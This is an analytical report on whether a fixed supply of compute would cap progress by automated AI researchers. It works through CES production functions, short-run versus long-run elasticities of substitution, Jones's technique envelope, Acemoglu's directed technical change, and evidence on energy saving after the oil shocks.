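# Short-run and long-run substitution between compute and researchers in automated AI research

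## Why a fixed supply of compute might hold back automated researchers

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has two main inputs, the labour of researchers and the computation, or "compute", used to test their ideas. AI systems already do part of the labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company uses AI in its own laboratories, gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher. If such systems arrive, the supply of research labour could grow hundreds of times over while the supply of chips grows far more slowly. Progress might then speed up enormously, or it might stall because there is too little compute to run experiments. The outcome depends largely on how far research labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, and on whether that elasticity rises once researchers have had time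 to reorganise their work.

Whether fixed compute holds back automated researchers matters most for a software intelligence explosion, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines as accelerating AI progress driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.) Automated researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and these find the next improvements sooner. This loop works only if extra research effort keeps producing progress without extra chips.

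### What AI research consumes

In this report, cognitive labour means the thinking work of research, whether people or AI systems do it. Compute has several uses. Experiment compute goes into test runs that inform research, such as training a small model with and without a change to see if the change helps. Compute also goes into the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Inference compute runs models after training, for customers and for the company's own automated researchers.

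Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. The shares of computation may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, used press reports of figures shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024.

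Cognitive labour could multiply because training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. Once a company has finished training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimates that the chips that trained a leading model of early 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. But if an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects better software to reduce that thinking time soon after full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems,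 each thinking 30 times faster, while its compute for experiments stays constant. By a crude count, the company would then have 900 times the labour.

Actual use is far below this but rising quickly. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. Running time overstates the agents' useful work, since people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that growth rate when it values the agents' work at the company's public prices.

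Chips accumulate more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. A single company can expand faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI has room to do so, since Epoch AI estimated that it used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Treating compute as fixed is therefore a fair approximation over weeks or months but a poor one over years. Automated researchers also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for experiments.

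### Substitution and the ceiling

Two inputs are complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, like lorries and drivers, and substitutes when one can replace the other, like gas and oil for heating a house. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is 0.7 and research labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to compute, a company will use roughly 7% more labour per unit of compute. Because this increase is smaller than the fall in price, labour's share of the budget falls and the share spent on compute, the scarce input, rises. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

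To get from σ to a forecast one needs a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice is the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to AI research, where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour. All three are scaled to equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means progress at ten times the present pace. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution σ through σ = 1/(1−ρ).

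If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ equals 1/L^|ρ|, so it shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit. The labour term vanishes, the bracket falls towards α, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). Progress cannot exceed this finite ceiling, however much labour is added. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|), which is about 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2.

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it contains 1/ρ, but its limit as ρ approaches 0 is the Cobb–Douglas function Y = K^α × L^(1−α). With K = 1 and α = 0.5, the pace is the square root of the labour. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore gives a tenfold speed-up, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives a hundredfold speed-up, with no cap. There is also no cap when ρ is positive, and returns diminish more gently.

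The speed-ups below follow from the formula with α = 0.5 and compute held fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the first column of speed-ups, where labour is multiplied by ten, the four upper rows range from 2.4 to 3.2, a spread that would be hard to detect in any real measure of research progress. We can therefore learn little about which row applies from experience with modest amounts of automation, since the rows differ clearly only at quantities of labour that nobody has yet observed.

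The ceiling is also sensitive to α. Forethought assumes 0.5 for convenience, but if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, α should equal compute's current share of that budget. Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute against $48 million of staff costs at MiniMax for the first three quarters of 2025, and $183 million against $72 million at Z.ai for the first half of that year. These figures suggest an α of roughly 0.7, though they fit the model only loosely, because the compute figures include final runs and the staff figures include people outside research. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.4 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to about 6 at ρ = −0.2.

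### The sceptics' argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the argument that Forethought set out to answer. Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated that if human or artificial effort were the only input to software research, a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not. The paper argues that effort is very probably not the only input, because progress also needs data from experiments. Of all software fields, AI has both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at around three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but the paper grants that it cannot show how strongly experiment compute and research effort complement each other.

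Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI, so it used one for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had put at 0.7 in 2014. Epoch AI argued that an elasticity that low would make a software-only explosion "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on research speed. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4, which implies a top speed about six times today's. (To two decimal places, ρ is −0.43 and the top speed is about five times today's.) But the ceiling limits only the speed of progress, so a laboratory working at six times today's pace would still eventually pass a tenfold improvement. For progress to fizzle out, ideas must also become harder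 to find as the easy ones run out, so that a capped research effort yields less and less progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two premises. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is research effort, a CES combination of compute and labour. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ determines whether proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve (φ above 1) or harder (φ below 1). When σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above 1, progress explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1, which is possible even while ideas are getting harder to find. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits F however many automated researchers are added, and an explosion requires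 φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant staff of humans would set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In their account, whether automated research leads to an explosion therefore depends almost entirely on whether σ is above or below 1, and their own estimates from company data fell on both sides.

The argument is weakest where it borrows an estimate of σ from manufacturing, which may not apply to AI research. As Forethought points out, estimates of this kind come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Applying them to a 900-fold increase is an enormous extrapolation, though the optimists have no data on increases that large either. Epoch AI described its own evidence as low in quality and left open that σ in AI research might be 1 or more. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*,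 written for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) restated the bottleneck argument but called his arguments against a software-only explosion "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

### The short run and the long run

The rest of this report examines the reply that a low elasticity may well describe research as laboratories now organise it, but that their methods developed when skilled people were scarce and can change. A researcher today might launch fifty training runs overnight because they can't spare a week to work out which three would be informative. If researchers' time became almost unlimited, spending the week would be the obvious choice. Forethought therefore expects that a sudden influx of millions of automated researchers would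 at first speed up progress only a little, as the sceptics say, and that the hard cap would lift once those researchers had reorganised the work to suit their own abundance. It cites the finding that elasticities measured over longer periods tend to be higher, which economists can explain by the choice of production techniques.

A technique is a way of organising research that suits a particular ratio of compute to cognitive labour. The short run is the period in which techniques stay fixed while the quantities of inputs change. The long run is a period long enough for researchers to redesign their techniques for the new mix of inputs. Neither has a set length. An industry that must put up new buildings may stay in the short run for decades, while a laboratory that only has to rewrite software might leave it in weeks.

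σ can differ between the short run and the long run, so one can accept the manufacturing figure for the short run without accepting it for the long run. The size of the long-run value is still disputed. Reorganisation does not guarantee an elasticity of 1. If some experiments can be neither shrunk nor replaced, the long-run value stays below 1 and there is still a ceiling, though perhaps a much higher one. Forethought's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which with α = 0.5 means a ceiling of at least 32. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, be equivalent to a hundred-thousandfold increase in training compute. Erdil's 10% refers to a different and smaller event, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but neither side is close to certain.

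It is also uncertain how soon the long run arrives. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. The short-run ceiling would then hardly be noticeable, and 900 times the labour might yield a speed-up of 10 to 30 times, compared with about five times under the old techniques. If reorganising research took five years, the higher elasticity would come too late to matter much for a software-only explosion, because compute would no longer be fixed. At the recent rate of growth, the world would by then be adding about a hundred times as much computing capacity each quarter as it does now.

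## How substitution becomes easier when techniques can change

Economists developed the theory behind this reply for factories, where the inputs are capital and labour. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, tried to reconcile several facts about growth. Income per person in the United States had grown at a roughly steady rate for 125 years, while computers and other machinery kept getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. A standard theorem of growth theory implies that both can be true only if production is Cobb–Douglas in the long run, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1. But most direct estimates of that elasticity were below 1. Cobb–Douglas also implies that capital's share of income stays constant, but between 1960 and 1996 it rose from about 25% to over 40% in American agriculture and fell from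 41% to 22% in car making.

Jones proposed that the elasticity of substitution is low in the short run and 1 in the long run. Statistical estimates and swings in capital's share would then reflect the short-run value, while steady growth would depend on the long-run one. Jones used 1 because it was required to explain steady growth, and nobody had measured it directly.

### Techniques and their envelope

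Jones treats a production technique as an idea, like a recipe that specifies the capital to use per worker, the instructions to follow, and the output that results. Each technique suits one ratio of capital to labour. In the strictest case, called a Leontief technique, adding a second worker to a one-person machine produces no extra output. Other techniques allow slightly more substitution, but a firm whose ratio of inputs changes a great deal still needs a different technique.

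Suppose capital stays fixed and we plot output against labour, with a separate curve for each known technique. Every curve climbs, bends near the ratio of labour to capital that suits its technique, and flattens out. A firm free to choose its technique will use the one whose curve is highest at its quantity of labour. The line along the tops of all the curves is their envelope. It bends less sharply than the curves beneath it because the firm switches techniques when the current one's curve starts to flatten. The short-run elasticity describes movement along one curve, and the long-run elasticity describes movement along the envelope.

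Jones writes this as

Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1−α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × (K\*)^α × (A\*L\*)^(1−α)

where K and L are the inputs actually in use and the starred quantities describe the technique. K\* and L\* are the amounts of capital and labour for which it is most "appropriate", and A\* is its productivity. The substitution parameter ρ is negative. When K = K\* and L = L\*, the square bracket equals 1 and only the Cobb–Douglas part remains. When the ratio of inputs differs from the one the technique suits, output falls short of K^α × (A\*L)^(1−α), which is what an equally productive technique designed for the actual inputs would yield.

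K is compute and L is cognitive labour. When a laboratory's methods suit its present staff, L\* equals its present labour. Reorganising the work around a larger supply of researchers raises L\*.

### A hundredfold increase in labour

Suppose K and K\* both equal 1, α is 0.5, ρ is −0.4, and productivity is fixed at A\* = 1 for every technique. Labour, L\* and output all start at 1. Labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed.

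With the old techniques, L\* is still 1. The labour term 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, its average with the compute term of 1 is 0.579, and raising that average to the power −2.5 gives an output of 3.9. If the laboratory redesigns its methods for 10 times the original labour, the bracket is 2.4 and the Cobb–Douglas part is the square root of 10, or 3.2, so output, the product of the two, is 7.7. If it redesigns them for 100 times the original labour, the bracket is 1 and output is the square root of 100, or 10.

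| L\* | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.86% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 18 | 0.72% |
| 100 | 10 | 57 | 0.50% |

Each technique still has a ceiling. Redesign raises it, but a final limit remains unless researchers can always redesign again. A partial redesign, using methods suited to ten times the labour, captures over 60% of the available gain. The last column shows how scarce compute is. Under the old techniques, an extra 1% of compute raises output almost in proportion, so a laboratory that suddenly gained many automated researchers would pay a great deal for more chips at first, and less after it had reorganised.

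By the same arithmetic, a technique designed for a hundred times today's labour would yield only 39% of today's output if used with today's labour. This is why laboratories do not already use such methods.

The example makes the optimistic assumption that a technique suited to 100 times the labour exists and is as productive as the present one. A\* enters the formula with an exponent of 0.5, so if the new technique had an A\* of about 0.15, output would be 3.9 again and the laboratory would gain nothing by switching.

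### Why the long-run elasticity might be exactly one

Jones's 2003 formula assumes the Cobb–Douglas envelope, a step he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The same paper also gives a first derivation of the envelope, which *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004) simplifies and extends. Jones supposes that researchers discover techniques at random. Each technique is Leontief, so with L units of labour and K units of capital, technique i produces the smaller of a_iL and b_iK, where a_i is its output per unit of labour and b_i its output per unit of capital.

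The two numbers come from independent Pareto distributions, which have long upper tails. The chance that a_i exceeds a given level a is proportional to a^(−u), and the chance that b_i exceeds b is proportional to b^(−v), where u and v are positive constants. A technique produces more than some amount y only if a_iL and b_iK both exceed y. Because the draws are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

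P(Y_i > y) = c × K^v × L^u × y^(−(u+v))

with c a constant. Now suppose that researchers have made N attempts, each of which yields one technique on average. If the number of techniques follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of random events, the chance that none of them produces more than y is

P(best ≤ y) = exp[−cN × K^v × L^u × y^(−(u+v))]

Capital and labour appear here only in the product K^v × L^u, so changing them rescales the distribution of the best available output without altering its shape. Expected output is therefore proportional to K^(v/(u+v)) × L^(u/(u+v)), provided u + v exceeds 1 so that the average exists. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, which allows substitution between capital and labour even though no single technique does.

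Jones also used a simulation to check that the result holds when techniques are less rigid. He gave each technique an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, let firms mix two techniques at a time, and drew about 500 techniques in each of 1,000 rounds. Output should have risen by about 0.333% for each 1% increase in capital per worker, and it rose by 0.325% in the simulation.

The proof has a limit that matters when compute is fixed. A Leontief technique never yields more than b_iK, however much labour is available. With a given stock of techniques, output therefore cannot exceed K times the largest b_i that anyone has found. The Cobb–Douglas formula stops applying before output reaches that cap, because the formula for the tail of a Pareto distribution holds only above a minimum value, and very large amounts of labour push the calculation below it. With compute fixed, only discovering better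 techniques raises the cap. In Jones's simulation v is 2.5, so raising the cap tenfold takes roughly 300 times as many research attempts. He chose that value for illustration, and the studies he cites on patents and scientific productivity suggest exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, at which the search would be much shorter. In AI research, b_i is the progress that a technique extracts from a unit of compute when labour is no constraint, so the long-run question is how high b_i is for the best technique that can be discovered.

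### What keeps firms on old techniques

Jones distinguishes between "local" and "global" production functions in his 2004 proof, but the proof does not involve time. A firm that knows a better technique could in principle adopt it overnight, so something else must explain why adjustment takes years.

One explanation is that the technique is built into the equipment. In "putty-clay" models, such as those of Caballero and Hammour (1998) and Gilchrist and Williams (2000), a firm can choose any ratio of capital to labour before it builds a machine, but not afterwards. The economy's average ratio then shifts only as firms add new machines. Jones was equally happy with this account and said that his paper did not depend on his own being true. The pace of substitution depends on the life of the equipment in putty-clay models and on the discovery of suitable techniques in his account. The ratio is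 less fixed for chips than for most machinery, since a laboratory can use the same cluster for one large experiment or a thousand small ones.

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, model the delay as a cost. Their firms choose from a frontier of technologies, along which greater efficiency in using capital means less efficiency in using labour. Moving along the frontier costs output. With a typical value from their estimates for the United States, changing the ratio of the two efficiencies by 1% in a quarter costs about 0.1% of output, and a 2% change costs about four times as much. Firms therefore spread a large change over many quarters. Their formula links the short-run elasticity, σ_SR, to the long-run one, σ_LR:

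σ_LR = σ_SR + (1 − σ_SR)² / (1 − σ_SR − η)

Here η measures the frontier's curvature with both efficiencies on logarithmic scales, and it must be less than 1 − σ_SR. The fraction is never negative, so the long-run elasticity is never below the short-run one. If the frontier is a straight line, η is 0 and the long-run elasticity is 1, whatever the short-run value. If the frontier bows outwards, η is negative, and each further 1% gain in capital's efficiency lowers labour's efficiency by a larger percentage than the last. With a short-run elasticity of 0.7, an η of −0.3 gives a long-run elasticity of 0.85, and an η of 0.15 gives 1.3.

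An outward bow seems plausible for research, because the first halving of an experiment's compute is probably easier than the fifth. The long-run elasticity would then stay below 1, but a higher elasticity could still raise the ceiling on the pace of research substantially. If the long-run function is itself CES with α at 0.5, the ceiling is about 5 times today's pace at an elasticity of 0.7 and about 50 times at 0.85.

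### How much rests on the assumptions

Independence is the least secure part of Jones's proof. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, objected that Jones had given no reason for it and that there was no evidence on how the two efficiencies of a technique go together. He kept the Pareto distributions but let a technique's efficiency with labour depend on its efficiency with capital. His parameter δ is 0 when the two are independent, positive when techniques that are good with one input tend to be good with the other, and negative when strength on one side tends to come with weakness on the other. If the techniques are Leontief and both Pareto exponents equal u, the long-run elasticity is

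σ = 1/(1 + uδ)

Small departures from independence change the elasticity considerably. With u = 2, a δ of 0.1 lowers it to 0.83 and a δ of 0.5 lowers it to 0.5. The elasticity falls because techniques that make one input productive tend to make the other productive too, which leaves few lopsided techniques worth switching to when one input becomes abundant. A negative δ raises the elasticity above 1, but Growiec finds that the technology frontier can then advance only up to a limit.

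The sign of δ in AI research is not obvious. A tool that catches bugs before a training run starts saves both researchers' time and compute, which suggests a positive δ. But δ could be negative if researchers save compute by spending more time extracting as much information as possible from each run. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and whether progress has a hard ceiling could depend on it.

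The Pareto assumption has better support. Jones cites work by Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel on German and American patents. They found that a Pareto distribution fits the values of the most valuable patents well, although a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner upper tail, fits the whole range better. Jones also relies on Kortum's theoretical result that random search produces steady exponential growth only if the upper tail is Pareto. With a thinner tail, growth gradually falls to zero. This result is a reason to expect Pareto tails in an economy that has grown steadily for a century, but it is weaker evidence for them in one research field over a few years. Other distributions lead to other elasticities. León-Ledesma and Satchi note that Growiec later derived a long-run CES function from Weibull distributions.

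Finding techniques also takes research. Jones suggests that the number of attempts, N, grows with the number of researchers. But N would also depend on compute, because new ways of doing AI research have to be tested. For example, a laboratory has to train some large models to learn whether results from small ones carry over. A shortage of compute could therefore slow the search for ways round the shortage, even if automated researchers were abundant. At least some of this compute is needed only once, because a laboratory can apply a validated technique to every later experiment. Jones also assumes that researchers draw techniques blindly, but they might find the right ones sooner if a shortage of one input led them to look for techniques that use less of it.

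### Estimates for capital and labour

The theory predicts that elasticities measured over longer periods should be higher. *σ* (Chirinko, 2008) surveyed the evidence on capital and labour. Most studies that used yearly or quarterly investment by whole economies found low values. An earlier survey by Chirinko put them between 0 and 0.3, and later studies found 0.18 for the United States and 0.32 and 0.44 for Britain. Methods designed to isolate long-run relationships mostly gave values between 0.3 and 0.7 in American and British data. Outliers included 1.2 in a study of Canada and 3.4 in one of Mexico. Chirinko concluded that the weight of the evidence favoured a value between 0.4 and 0.6 and "rather strongly" rejected the Cobb–Douglas value of 1.

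The survey therefore supports the claim that elasticities rise over time, but not that they reach 1. If a long-run elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6 applied directly to AI research, with α at 0.5, it would cap progress at 1.6 to 2.8 times today's pace. That ceiling is lower than the one implied by the manufacturing estimate the sceptics relied on.

Later work supports this. In *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, Chirinko and Mallick (2017) filtered short-lived fluctuations out of industry data and found that standard methods, which leave them in, give estimates 40% to 70% lower than theirs. But their preferred long-run value in a working-paper version was still only 0.40. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for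 publication bias and two features of method.

Some evidence points the other way. Balistreri, McDaniel and Wong (2002) estimated elasticities for 28 industries covering the whole American economy and could not reject a value of 1 in 20 of them, although an imprecise estimate is consistent with many values. Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* lists two earlier estimates for whole economies that are above 1: 1.25 by Karabarbounis and Neiman, and 1.3 to 1.6 by Piketty.

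The "long-run" estimates may also not capture Jones's long run. In one of the methods that Chirinko favours, economists divide the data into two periods, average each, and compare the changes across firms. Any technical change common to all the firms goes into a constant term, so it does not count as substitution. If a whole industry redesigned its methods because labour had become expensive, this method would miss most of the effect.

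Incomplete adjustment may also be a problem. In a working-paper version of *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, León-Ledesma and Satchi (2016) generated artificial data from an economy whose elasticity was 0.2 in the short run and 1 in the long run. An ordinary regression on these data gave 0.6, well within the range economists find in real data. This shows that the usual estimates are compatible with a long-run elasticity of 1, but it is not evidence for that value, because an economy with a constant elasticity of 0.6 could produce the same estimate.

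Computers are an exception to the low short-run figures. Chirinko's survey includes estimates of 1.59 for American investment in computers and 1.33 for British, several times the values for investment as a whole. These estimates cannot simply be applied to AI research, because they describe how readily firms bought more computers as computers became cheaper. Automated research would require the reverse, substituting abundant labour for scarce computers.

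### From factories to AI research

Forethought's Tom Davidson used Jones's idea as one of several reasons to expect a high elasticity in AI research. He argued that because Cobb–Douglas describes long-run growth well, we should take values of ρ very close to 0 as seriously as economists' lower estimates, which he had heard range from −1.2 to −0.15. The reorganisation he expects from automated researchers would be a move along the envelope.

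He adds that there may be many routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing experiments better, or improving the software around a model, each with its own ρ. A laboratory would end up on whichever route makes the best use of abundant labour. This is the envelope again, and it helps the optimists because the envelope has no ceiling if even one route has none. But if every route has a ceiling, the envelope's ceiling is the highest of them.

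Davidson also offers a limiting case, which he thinks may come from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Infinitely many AI researchers could work through the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and so replace all experiments with thought. Davidson grants that this is not feasible in practice. The case also assumes that cognitive labour requires no compute, but automated researchers run on chips, and a model would use far more computation to simulate a training run by thinking than the run itself would use.

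Extending the argument from factories to laboratories assumes that techniques for very labour-rich research exist and are nearly as productive as present ones. Economic history is little help in judging this. Jones's formula applies equally well to increases and decreases in capital per worker, but growth has mostly brought increases, and Jones's main examples are techniques that put the extra capital to use. Automated AI research would need techniques for the opposite change, with hundreds of times more labour for each unit of compute.

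*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a CES function is static. It relates one period's inputs to the same period's output, and leaves out how accumulated discoveries make the same chips and researchers more productive later. A low elasticity therefore does not by itself determine whether progress would accelerate. But such discoveries are different from a change of technique in Jones's sense. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for every experiment raises output at all ratios of labour to compute, much as a rise in A\* would. The long-run elasticity rises only if researchers find methods that work especially well when labour is plentiful. A forecast that counts the same discovery as both a general productivity gain and a rise in elasticity will overstate how much progress is possible with fixed compute.

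## Whether scarcity steers invention toward saving the scarce input

Economists have long suspected that inventors look hardest for ways to save whatever has become expensive. John Hicks proposed this in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932, and later economists called it induced innovation. Jones instead assumed that researchers find techniques at random.

But the price of an input is only one factor in how profitable an invention is. Another is the input's abundance, because a tool that works with an abundant input has more uses. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) combines both factors in one model.

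### The price effect and the market-size effect

In Acemoglu's model, some tools work with one input and some with the other, and inventors develop whichever kind pays better. Let the inputs be compute, K, and cognitive labour, L. The formula that Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture notes, gives for the value of a new compute-side tool relative to a new labour-side one then becomes

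V_K/V_L = (p_K/p_L)^(1/β) × K/L

where p_K and p_L are the prices of compute-intensive and labour-intensive work, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose labour multiplies while compute stays fixed. K/L falls, so a compute-side tool has relatively little to work on and loses value. This is the market-size effect. But compute-intensive work also becomes relatively scarce, so p_K/p_L rises and the tool gains value, which is the price effect.

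The elasticity of substitution σ determines which effect is larger. With technology fixed and prices adjusting to quantities, the value of compute-side tools relative to labour-side ones, V_K/V_L, is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ). If labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed, this relative value rises about sevenfold when σ is 0.7 and falls to about a third of its original level when σ is 1.3. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel.

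If σ is below 1, a laboratory with many automated researchers and few chips would have the researchers work on getting more out of each chip. If σ is above 1, it would do better to build tools that make the researchers more productive, but then the shortage of chips would not cap its progress. The incentive to save compute is therefore strongest when the shortage of chips limits progress most. With labour up 100-fold, σ at 0.7 and α at 0.5, making chips 1% more effective raises output by about 0.88%, while making researchers 1% more effective raises it by only about 0.12%. Acemoglu's inventors sell to a market, whereas a laboratory would mostly use its own inventions, but the incentive works in the same direction.

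In Acemoglu's model, when the short-run elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, invention raises the elasticity but leaves it below 1, so the bottleneck loosens only partly. With technology fixed, the price of one input relative to the other varies with the ratio of their quantities raised to the power −1/σ. Once inventors have responded, the exponent becomes σ − 2, which implies a long-run elasticity of 1/(2 − σ). A short-run elasticity of 0.7, for example, becomes 0.77.

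The lecture notes also cover a version in which past inventions make later ones easier. Its key parameter, d, is 0 when an advance of either kind helps later work on both kinds equally, and 1 when it helps only later work of its own kind, so that compute-saving advances make further compute-saving advances easier. The long-run elasticity is (1 − dσ)/(2 − σ − d). The table applies this formula to a short-run σ of 0.7, treating the long-run relation as a CES function with α = 0.5 and compute fixed.

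| Technology | Elasticity | Ceiling on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.70 | 5 times today's |
| Responds, d = 0 | 0.77 | 10 times |
| Responds, d = 0.5 | 0.81 | 20 times |
| Responds, d = 0.9 | 0.93 | about 5,000 times |
| Responds, d = 1 | 1 | none |

The result hardly changes with d until d is close to 1, where it changes enormously. Acemoglu concedes that d is not easy to measure. Setting d to 1 is also a strong assumption, because it means that a constant research effort keeps improving the use of each input by the same percentage every year.

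### Energy after the oil shocks

Energy is the best-studied test, because its price jumped in 1973 and firms could not quickly do without it. In *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012) modelled the American economy as a CES function of fossil energy and a bundle of capital and labour. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from yearly data for 1949 to 2009, choosing the value that made technology improve as smoothly as possible. The estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so it was indistinguishable from zero. When they tried 0.8 instead, the data implied an implausible 350% improvement in energy-saving technology in a single year of the 1990s.

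With an elasticity of substitution near zero, the economy's fossil-energy efficiency grew by 0.15% a year up to 1973 and by 2.44% a year afterwards. Growth was fastest between 1973 and 1981, at 3.69% a year, and slowed to 1.80% between 1982 and 1998, when energy prices were falling. The acceleration began with the first oil shock, with no delay visible in yearly data. Efficiency here is measured as whatever the inputs and prices leave unexplained, so these figures cannot separate new inventions from firms installing efficient equipment that already existed. The distinction matters little for a forecast about AI research, since a laboratory gains from either.

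The response was prompt but small. At 2.44% a year, energy efficiency takes 29 years to double. There was also a trade-off. Over the medium run, each extra percentage point of yearly growth in the efficiency of capital and labour went with 1.23 points less growth in energy efficiency. A laboratory that moved its researchers to work on saving compute would face the same trade-off, though a milder one if it had researchers to spare.

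Energy's share of national income was about 3% in 1949, rose steeply after 1973, fell just as steeply between 1981 and the late 1990s, and then rose again. Hassler and colleagues saw no obvious long-run trend. They built a growth model in which firms cannot substitute for energy at all in the short run, but energy's share settles at a constant level in the long run, which amounts to a long-run elasticity of 1. That elasticity comes from the model's assumption that a given research effort always yields the same percentage gain, as in the bottom row of the table, and not from the data.

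Their forecasts of the share have fallen. The 2012 paper put it near one half if oil were the only source of energy, and just under 30% with an alternative source. A later version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019), put it a little below 10%, compared with 100% if nobody directed invention towards saving energy. The published article (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) still found that substitution is very hard in the short run.

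Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, agree about the short run, with a quarterly elasticity of 0.026, but give prices a smaller role. They find that a jump in energy prices substantially raises energy-saving technology in the United States after a lag, and that such jumps account for about a third of the variation in it after eight years. They attribute most of the rest to breakthroughs unrelated to prices, perhaps encouraged by government programmes such as Energy Star. Their statistical method assigns as much of the remaining variation as possible to these breakthroughs, so the split is rough. They also find that price shocks cause recessions and crowd out other kinds of innovation. A laboratory short of chips could likewise become more efficient and still progress more slowly than one with plenty.

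### What patents show about timing

Patents record inventions more directly. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices strongly increased energy innovation. An earlier draft, Popp (1999), sorted the patents into 22 groups, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat. Its estimates imply that a 10% rise in energy prices raises a group's share of all patent applications by about 1.2% in the same year and by another 4.5% or so in the next.

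Patenting grew fastest in fields that had barely existed. Solar patent applications rose from 10 in 1972 to 367 in 1977, while those for general heat exchange, a mature field, rose from 340 to 505. Popp suspected that some of the first wave came from ideas inventors already had "off the shelf", which became worth developing only when energy was expensive. AI research may likewise have labour-intensive methods that nobody pursued while researchers were scarce.

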